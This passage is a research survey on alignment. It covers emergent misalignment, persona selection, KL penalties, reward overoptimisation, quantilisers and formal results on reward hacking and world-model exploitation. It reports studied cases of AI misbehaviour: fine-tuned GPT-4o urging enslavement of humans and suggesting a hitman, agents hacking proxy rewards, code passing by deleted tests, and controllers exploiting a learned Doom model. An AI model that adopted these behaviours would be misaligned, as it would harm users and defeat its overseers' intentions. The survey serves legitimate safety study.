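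An old story by Yudkowsky illustrates Barnett's point. A man asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. The man wanted her alive and unhurt, but a complete list of such conditions would be very long. GPT-4 doesn't need the list to give about the same answer as an ordinary person when asked whether throwing the mother out is a good way to rescue her. Barnett stressed that GPT-4 does more than understand human values internally. A system that merely understood them might lie or stay silent, but anyone can question GPT-4 and use its answers. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about the outcomes.

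Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He had always thought the hard part was getting human values into a system's preferences, which is different from getting them into its predictive model and much harder. He compared the progress with GPT-4 to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need good bearings but is not held up by the lack of them.

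In the replies to Barnett's post, one critic remarked that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Defenders answered that the person on the phone would be slower than the AI and would lack the context, while a language model could be part of the AI and share all of the AI's knowledge. Another participant thought that what matters is how easily training finds human values compared with other goals. If a better world model shortened the description of human values from 1,000 bits to 200, and that of a rival goal from 900 to 100, both goals would be easier to specify, but training that favours simple goals would still favour the rival by 100 bits.

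In a further reply, someone challenged Yudkowsky's side by asking how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Nobody offered a test that would settle the question. Commenters were still arguing about a version of it under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, where one held that no known method reliably makes a model care about the state of the world rather than about signs of success. Another pointed out that current models are less likely than earlier ones to get code to "pass" by deleting the tests.

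Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference is hard to apply to language models, because pretraining turns predictions into behaviour. A base model that gives a 90% probability to a passer-by helping an injured stranger will also write about such help 90% of the time, and in a dialogue it may offer the help itself. A world-model planner separates the two by design. Its predictions come from the world model and its preferences from the reward and value functions, so it could predict human judgements perfectly and ignore them. Barnett's point is still useful to the planner's designer, who could use a judge that scores outcomes in words people understand. But a planner that maximised the judge's scores would also find outcomes that the judge wrongly approves of, which is again reward hacking.

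### What happens when researchers change the text

If text supplies behaviour, different text should produce different behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch on text that differed in its content about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens.

The team trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, it used a list of blocked terms to filter out documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data. The team trained two more models on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. One set of documents described AI systems that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the other described AI systems that considered the bad option and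 rejected it.

The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios, but none were based on the textbook scenarios.

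| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would produce the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% and 51% may reflect a small model's confusion as much as any bad tendency. The extra stories about bad AI also made no difference on the textbook questions. The result for good AI is much stronger, since it carried over to situations the team had written no documents about.

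The effect persisted after further training. Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same supervised fine-tuning, then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. Unexpectedly, the model given bad examples ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The team suggests that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been exposed to plenty of it. Removing bad characters from the text is therefore not obviously the right policy, and in this experiment adding good ones worked far better.

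The method also needed little training. Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of base-model training gave 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. Average scores on ability tests fell by only two to four percentage points.

These models are small and were tested on questions with two options, and choosing the right action in a quiz is easier than taking it during a long task. Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one training run per mixture, and did not test RLVR. The important limitation for planning agents, though, is that all four models were trained on human writing. Even the model with the filtered data had more than 450 billion tokens of it. The experiment shows that stories about AI affect how a language model answers questions about AI, but not how a model would behave if it had never learned from human text.

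### Bad characters come with the text

Training on text can also make a model's behaviour worse, and quite suddenly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to say that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On selected questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. This effect, which the researchers call emergent misalignment, was stronger in the more capable GPT-4.1, at about 50%, and nearly absent in weaker models.

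The controls make the finding interesting. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. The original study, *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley, Tan and colleagues, repeated the insecure-code training ten times and each control six times, so a single unlucky run can't explain the difference. The damage seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it.

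Betley and Warncke's team told a language model to be evil and had it continue number sequences. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The team then trained GPT-4o on them, leaving out the instruction to be evil. Training on these numbers was enough to make GPT-4o give misaligned answers, mostly to questions in a format close to that of the training data.

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, 2026), to predict text in pretraining, a network has to model the people and characters in it, including their aims and personalities. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

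A small calculation shows how this could produce emergent misalignment. Suppose the network initially assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being a decent programmer and 2% to it being a saboteur. A saboteur would hide a security hole in the code 90% of the time, and a decent programmer would leave one by mistake 1% of the time. After a single insecure example, the odds of a saboteur to a decent programmer are 0.02 × 0.9 to 0.98 × 0.01, so the probability of a saboteur rises to about 65%. Saboteurs in books and films tend to have other bad qualities, which the Assistant could then show too. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would write it equally often, and the probability would stay at 2%. Developers use this effect deliberately in inoculation prompting, where they change the request so that a bad-looking answer no longer implies a bad character.

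Some of the characters come from stories about AI. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the standard example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. In a more harmless case, a Claude model running a vending business promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

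Evidence also comes from inside the networks. Certain patterns of activity appear when a model reads text by a sarcastic or sycophantic person, and strengthening those patterns makes the Assistant sarcastic or sycophantic. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control a model's character traits. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment even in a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it doesn't depend on the training that turns a base model into an assistant. That fits the idea that the bad characters were there from pretraining. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by adding good AI characters to the pretraining text, but it didn't work.

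Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of the network's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The network might have its own aims and play the Assistant for its own reasons, like Yudkowsky's actress. Or it might be more like a simulator, with no aims beyond producing a plausible Assistant. The experiments so far are compatible with both possibilities, because they measure the character's behaviour and the patterns behind it in situations where a network with secret aims would stay in character.

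If the persona account is roughly right, human text links behaviours that have no connection in the task itself. In writing by and about people, someone who secretly sabotages code is also more likely to lie and to wish others harm, and someone honest about small things is usually honest about large ones. Training on one behaviour therefore changes the others too, for better or worse. The boat in Coast Runners that circled for points had no such links. Its reward hacking didn't make it malicious in other ways, but rewarding it for finishing the race would not have given it any scruples either. A planner without human text should be free of emergent misalignment in Betley's sense, but its designers would have to train or specify separately each kind of restraint that a language model can learn together with the others.

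This is an inference, because nobody has compared two equally capable agents that differ only in whether they learned from human text. The comparison is hard to set up. Agents can learn both skills and restraint from text, so an agent trained without it is usually much less capable in any situation that involves people, and MuZero's board games had no bystanders to treat well or badly. A game such as Minecraft might allow a partial test. Researchers could train one agent from recordings of considerate players and another by reward alone, wait until both were equally good at finding diamonds, then place a village between them and the diamonds and see whether either agent damaged it. This would test the influence of recorded play, not text, and the agent trained by reward alone might take a very long time to catch up.

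## What restrains optimisation when there is no human-like starting policy?

A language model pretrained on human text mostly behaves decently, and the KL penalty in RLHF discourages large departures from that behaviour during later training. MuZero and DreamerV3 start by acting roughly at random, so a penalty for leaving their starting policy would mostly hold back learning. Understanding exactly how the penalty protects a language model would help in finding a substitute for these agents.

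### The arithmetic of the KL penalty

Written out for a single request with possible answers x, the RLHF objective from Section 1 is

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π_ref(x))

The second sum is the KL distance. The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) + β log Z, and substitute that into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

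β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL distance between two policies is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula has the same form as Bayesian updating. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues note that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

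Suppose an agent can do a job honestly, do it lazily, or exploit a fault in the reward function. The proxy reward, which training uses in place of what the designer wants, is 1 for honest work, 0 for lazy work and 5 for the exploit. A reference policy learned from people gives these actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2999 and 0.0001. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by e, 1 and e⁵, which gives 1.903, 0.300 and 0.015. Dividing each by their total, 2.218, gives the first row of the table.

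| Reference policy | β | Honest | Lazy | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 1 | 85.8% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Learned from people | 0.5 | 67.4% | 3.9% | 28.7% |
| Uniform | 1 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

In the first row, the exploit has by far the highest reward, but the agent almost never chooses it because people almost never do. With a uniform reference, which gives each action a probability of one third, the same penalty does almost nothing to prevent the exploit. Even a much larger β would only lower the exploit's probability to one third.

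The last row roughly describes an agent that learns from scratch. DreamerV3 adds a bonus for its policy's entropy, a standard measure of randomness. The KL distance from a uniform policy over n actions is log n minus this entropy, so the bonus is in effect a KL penalty with a uniform reference. Because that reference gives every action the same probability, the bonus discourages an exploit no more than any other action.

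Many RL algorithms also limit how far each update moves the policy from its most recent version. This slows the change but doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually move. If the agent in the example trains with β = 1, then trains again with the result as its new reference, the formula multiplies by exp(r) twice. The exploit reaches 28.7%, the same as after one round with β = 0.5. After ten rounds the agent would almost always choose it.

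### How far a policy can move before it gets worse

Even a good reference only protects a policy that stays fairly close to it. To measure how close, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and RL trained GPT-3 models to score well with the proxies. As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed the formula

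R = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a were 1 and b were 0.5, for example, it would peak at a KL distance of about 7.4 nats (the unit of KL distance when using natural logarithms), and the whole gain would be gone by about 55.

Training the proxy on more data reduced the damage. A KL penalty, however, didn't improve the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Early stopping works for a language model because the model is already useful before RL begins. If an agent learning from scratch were stopped early, it would still be a beginner.

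*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

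√min(log M, K)

A designer should therefore increase the budget in proportion to log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the budget can roughly double, but improvement rises by only about 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Large departures from the reference thus take a great deal of human feedback to make safe, and an agent that starts at random must move far from its starting policy.

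### Failures with a human-like reference

In the three-action example, the penalty restrains optimisation only because the exploit's reward is limited to 5. If the reward were 10, the agent would choose the exploit 50% of the time with β = 1, even with the reference policy learned from people.

Things are worse if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then gain arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while doing no better than the reference at the real task. Suppose the reference policy produces an answer with a mistaken reward of at least t with probability 1/t². A new policy that produces such answers with probability 10/t gains about 10 in average reward. With t = 1,000, the KL divergence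 is about 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it is about 0.00015 nats, and the new policy behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time. If the probability of such an answer under the reference policy fell off exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seem to have light tails. Using an automated search for high-scoring text, they found an input so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They also prove that light-tailed errors are harmless if they are independent of an answer's true quality, but think that real errors probably aren't independent. Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed problem, even for agents that never learned from text. The fixed reward in RLVR is capped in this way. But a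 cap of 5 would still allow the exploit worth 5 in the example.

A reference policy that imitates a person has a different weakness. Section 3 left open how much RL an imitator can undergo before Cohen and Hutter's safety argument stops applying. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which they wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gives a discouraging answer. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't be sure what the person would do, so it gives some probability to many actions the person would never take, especially simple ones. RL can then find these actions and make them more likely.

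The proof considers an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the person and favours short programs. For each hypothesis, there is a second one that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour, so no earlier observation can distinguish the two. If the second program is 30 bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the first. Switching to reward-maximising behaviour then adds only about 21 nats to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, however long the behaviour continues. More data about the person helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

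Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher and got more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded more positive. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, which the reward model scored as neutral, and most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. Another language model, used to compare transcripts, rated the original Mixtral teacher better than this one 89% of the time. Even with a budget of 10 nats, which allows the agent to make a behaviour about 22,000 times more likely, the teacher was often silent. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher like that, so the agent probably behaved very unlike real people despite staying close to the model of them. The silent teacher is harmless, and the experiment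 doesn't test whether a much more capable agent could reach a dangerous policy with as little KL divergence.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person assigns it. If the hypotheses disagree too much, the imitator asks a human for help. They prove that, with high probability, limiting an agent's KL divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as applying the same limit to its divergence from the actual person. The method would work with recorded actions as well as with text, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also expect it to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

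### Trusted policies without text

A human-like reference can also come from behaviour rather than language. Dreamer 4 used a policy trained to imitate Minecraft contractors. Such a reference has the same weakness as Mixtral, perhaps more severely, because a few thousand hours of play cover far fewer situations than the internet.

A designer who already has a controller that works acceptably can use it as the reference policy, without any human data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested this in four simulated tasks without text. In one, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic on a motorway. The true reward depends on total commuting time and the proxy reward on average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary human driving. An agent that maximised average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving freely but left the cars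 on the ramps stuck indefinitely.

A penalty on actions, like the one in RLHF, can miss this kind of failure, because small changes in action add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step ended up with blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised differences in how often the two policies reach each state and take each action in it. They also replaced the KL distance with the χ² divergence. The χ² divergence is the average ratio between the two frequencies, minus 1, while KL is the average of the ratio's logarithm. In the second row of the three-action example, the KL distance is about 2.2 and the χ² divergence about 820, so χ² is much more sensitive when an action that was almost never taken becomes fairly common.

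Their objective is

proxy reward − λ√χ²

with λ = σ√(1 − r²). Here σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the trusted policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under that policy. They prove that if this objective is higher than the trusted policy's own proxy reward, the new policy also earns more true reward than the trusted one. A designer would have to estimate r, though, since nobody can observe the true reward directly.

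| True reward (higher is better) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato-watering robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| RL on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| RL on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

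These results are the best counterexample to the idea that only human text can restrain an RL agent. They somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because each figure is for the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer without access to the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. All four tasks also had a tolerable policy to start from.

### Choosing at random among good options

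Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a different restraint, the quantiliser, which uses the rank of each action's reward but not its size. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 ranks the actions by proxy reward and samples from the top 10% of the reference policy's probability. In the three-action example, that top tenth consists of 0.0001 for the exploit and 0.0999 for honest work, so the agent chooses the exploit 0.1% of the time, and would do so even if the exploit's reward were a million.

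A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does. If the reference policy causes an average hidden harm of k, the quantiliser causes at most k/q. As with the KL penalty, this bound is only reassuring if the reference policy is good. With a uniform reference policy over the three actions, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would choose the exploit every time.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested the method using recordings of people playing three simple games. In Hopper, the true reward was for moving a one-legged robot forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the RL agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers earned more true reward than the RL agents in all three games. One quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation of the players in Hopper, but the quantilisers did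 slightly worse than imitation in the other two games. Carey also notes that other researchers had independently arrived at quantilisation for planning with a learned world model, where it can limit model exploitation.

Quantilisation could work without any human reference if good outcomes were common and reward errors were rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that an agent that maximises its observed reward can do almost as badly as possible even when that reward is wrong in very few states. Suppose there are 100 states, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the observed reward is false in two of them. The maximiser may settle permanently in a bad state whose observed reward is 1. A quantiliser that chose at random among the 20 states with the highest observed rewards would pick a state with a false reward at most 10% of the time. Finding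 a diamond in Minecraft doesn't meet the first condition, because almost every random sequence of actions fails.

### Shorter horizons and less search

A designer can also limit how far ahead an agent looks by lowering the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, the maze robot in Section 1 circled a block forever to collect 0.2 per move. With γ = 0.5, circling is worth 0.4 and driving to a charger three moves away is worth 0.6, so the robot drives there. But from ten moves away, the advantage of driving is less than 0.002, and a small error in the value function would be enough to hide it. Lowering γ therefore stops the hack but also removes most of the robot's ability to plan long routes.

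Limiting search only when the agent acts is less effective than it sounds, because the policy network may already have learned from the results of earlier searches, as MuZero's seems to have done in Atari. The limit would have to apply during training too.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical reason for limiting capability. They study agents that maximise a fixed reward based only on outcomes, in a world where most possible outcomes are bad for the designer. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. A random policy is safe. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and stays there. They prove that the right amount of capability between these two extremes gives valuable results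 without catastrophe. A designer would still have to find that amount for a real agent, and competitors might build more capable agents.

### Does restraint remove competence?

Byrnes thinks none of this will carry over to the RL agents he expects. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines a critic who argues that strong optimisation against an RLHF reward model is harmless, because the language model just starts printing "bean bean bean". Byrnes replies that this happens because a language model gets its competence from pretraining, so the KL penalty prevents RL from making the model dumber. In an agent that gets its competence from RL, the same penalty would prevent RL from making it smarter. He doubts such an agent would get beyond "writhing around" without strong optimisation.

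Arithmetic supports him when the penalty is measured from an untrained policy. A policy that reliably holds down the button for the 400 steps needed to break a Minecraft block, as in Section 2, diverges from a random choice among 25 actions by 400 × log 25, or about 1,290 nats. The Mixtral-based teacher went silent with a budget of 20 nats. A budget tight enough to exclude bad behaviour would therefore also prevent the agent from breaking a single block.

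The objection is weaker if the agent starts from a competent policy. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the agents with Laidlaw's χ² penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the trusted policy and RL on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the penalty limited them to 11%. All three agents learned without text. But no trusted policy exists for the company-founding agents that mainly concern Byrnes.

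Designers might try to build a reference policy in stages, by having people check each improved policy before it becomes the next reference. But they would have to catch exploits early. In the three-action example, the exploit has a probability of 0.7% after one round with β = 1, so a reviewer who watched 100 runs would have about an even chance of seeing it. If the reviewer missed it, the next round would raise its probability to 29%.

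## How do agents exploit errors in their rewards and in their world models?

In the three-action example in Section 4, the reward function contained an exploit by assumption. Two theoretical papers show that, on any rich set of policies, a designer can rule out exploits in a reward or world model only if that reward or model ranks all the policies correctly. Experimental results are somewhat less discouraging, because an agent has to find a fault before it can exploit it.

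### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π, which is the discounted reward it earns on average. The true reward gives every policy a value J_true, and the proxy gives it a value J_proxy. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

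J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

An agent can exploit an error in its reward when switching from one policy to another increases its proxy reward but makes it worse at the real task. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy and true rewards are called unhackable.

Suppose a cleaning robot only chooses which rooms to clean, and its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks one set of rooms above another when the owner prefers the second. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. Some sets tie under one reward and not the other, but the proxy never reverses the owner's preference. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. Ignoring differences in value between rooms can cause the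 same problem. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more for the attic and bedroom together (2) than for the kitchen alone (1), although the owner values them at 2.5 and 3.

Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can choose randomly between actions. Suppose the proxy leaves out the kitchen. A robot that only cleans the attic, on a random half of days, averages 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's reward. A robot that only cleans the kitchen, every day, earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward, so the proxy ranks the first robot higher even though it is worse for the owner.

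Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose a set of policies contains at least one policy together with all its close neighbours (policies with slightly different action probabilities). Two rewards are then unhackable, meaning that they never rank two policies in opposite orders, only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This still holds when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, since these sets also contain a policy with all its close neighbours. With a finite list of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers just two policies, the proxy's best policy and a reference policy, and shows that its repaired proxy and the true reward never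 rank them in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It treats both directions of disagreement alike, so a dishwashing reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. No robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A reward can therefore be hackable even if no agent is likely to hack it.

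### When a world model is exploitable

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, carry the definition over to world models. The reward now stays fixed, and the comparison is between the real environment and the learned model of it. The model is exploitable if there are policies π and π′ with

J_model(π) > J_model(π′) and J_real(π) < J_real(π′)

Suppose the maze robot gets a reward of 1 at the goal, with γ = 0.9, and the real route takes seven steps. Its world model contains one error: it predicts that the robot can drive through a certain wall, which would bring it to the goal in three steps. If each step discounts the reward once, the plan through the wall is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the real route 0.9⁷ = 0.478. (Section 1 left the first move undiscounted, which would make the values 0.81 and 0.531 and leave the ranking as it is.)

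| Plan | Value in the world model | Value in the real maze |
|---|---|---|
| Through the wall, three steps | 0.729 | 0 |
| Around the wall, seven steps | 0.478 | 0.478 |

The planner chooses the wall and earns nothing. If it plans again from the same square with the same model, it will choose the wall again.

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues prove that exploitation is about as hard to rule out as hacking. On any set that contains a policy and all its close neighbours, a world model is exploitable unless the policies have the same ranking in the model as in reality, or all have the same value in one of the two. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, there is one direction in which value in the model rises fastest and one in which real value does. If these directions differ, some small step raises the value in the model and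 lowers the real one, so the policies before and after that step are a reversed pair. If the directions are the same everywhere, the policies must have the same ranking in the model as in reality. The full proof also shows that agreement in one small region extends to the whole space, which follows because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities.

Every case of exploitation can also be rewritten as a case of hacking. Let F(π) list how often a policy takes each action in each square of the real maze, with later visits discounted, and define a new reward

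R′ = F(wall plan) − F(real route)

This reward pays for moves that the wall plan makes more often and charges for moves that the real route makes more often. In the real maze, the wall plan beats the real route under R′ by the sum of the squared differences, which is always positive. The robot with the faulty model therefore ranks these two plans just as a robot with a perfect model would if its designer had mistakenly rewarded it for pushing at walls. (The construction only reproduces the ranking of these two plans, so it doesn't follow that the two robots behave alike in general.)

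An error in the reward cannot always be restated as an error in the world model. Suppose the true reward is given for pressing a red button and the proxy reward for pressing a blue one. A robot that always presses red does better than one that always presses blue under the true reward, and worse under the proxy. A world model that is wrong about what happens after each press could not reverse the true reward's ranking, because that reward depends only on which button the robot presses.

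The general guarantee that holds for rewards when the list of policies is finite has no counterpart for world models. The paper's counterexample has two rooms, each with one button that pays 1 and one that pays nothing. One policy presses the paying button in both rooms, one presses it in neither, and one presses it in only one room. Their order is the same whatever a world model predicts about movement between the rooms, so no model can rank them differently from reality but still safely. The example is harmless, since nothing can go wrong with these three policies. The researchers suspect that no simple condition would provide a similar guarantee for world models.

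These theorems assume that there are finitely many situations and actions, that the agent can reach every situation, and that the discount factor is below 1. In the main result, policies choose actions based on the current situation, which the agent observes in full. The theorems also assume that the reward function is correct and only the predictions of what happens next are wrong. A robot arm with a camera violates several of these assumptions, and Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues leave such cases to future work. DreamerV3 also learns to predict its reward, so it can be wrong about both the reward and what happens next. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the loss from each kind of error separately and derives how to divide a data budget between reducing the two.

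### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a tolerance. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the model favours one by more than ε and reality favours the other by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's worst error, which is the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next situations after any single action. No reversal larger than ε can occur if

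1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent's rewards still matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The right side is what the paper calls the safe horizon. If δ is 0.01, the formula limits reversals to about 0.83 at γ = 0.9, where no policy can be worth more than 10. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is ten times longer and the limit is about 50 out of a possible 100, so the possible damage is about sixty times larger.

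This is the best possible bound that uses only δ and γ, but it can be very loose for a particular model. In two of the paper's small examples with γ = 0.9, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52.

The bound is also not much use in the maze. After the robot drives at the wall, the model puts all the probability on the wrong square, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε. The reversal in the maze is about 0.25, the smaller of the two gaps in the table. The bound rules out a reversal of that size only if γ is at most 0.2, which would make a goal seven steps away worth about 0.00001. The bound would be just as weak if the model were right about every other move in the maze, because δ measures the largest error, not the average one.

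### The agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case of model exploitation predates MuZero and comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018; unrelated to the 2026 survey of that name). *World Models* used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. From 10,000 games of random play, one network learned to compress each image and another learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the predicted game.

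In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the controller could read the predictor's internal memory, which is like giving a player access to the inner workings of the game engine.

Their remedy was to make the predicted game more random, using a setting called temperature:

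| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent played almost perfectly inside the model but slightly worse than random in the real game. This probably reflects a bad model more than the agent's exploiting it, because at that temperature the predicted monsters failed to shoot no matter what the agent did. At a temperature of 1.15, the predicted game was harder than the real one, and the agent beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820. Higher temperatures made the predicted game too hard to learn from. Another drawback of adjusting the temperature is that the researchers could only tell that 1.15 was the right setting by testing the agents in the real game.

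The evidence for more recent agents is mostly indirect. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) fed the same actions to a real environment and to a learned model of it. In Crafter, a simple survival game, lava appeared in the real game from the second step but never in the model's prediction. An agent trained on that prediction would have had no reason to avoid the lava, but this test only compared the two futures and did not let an agent exploit the difference.

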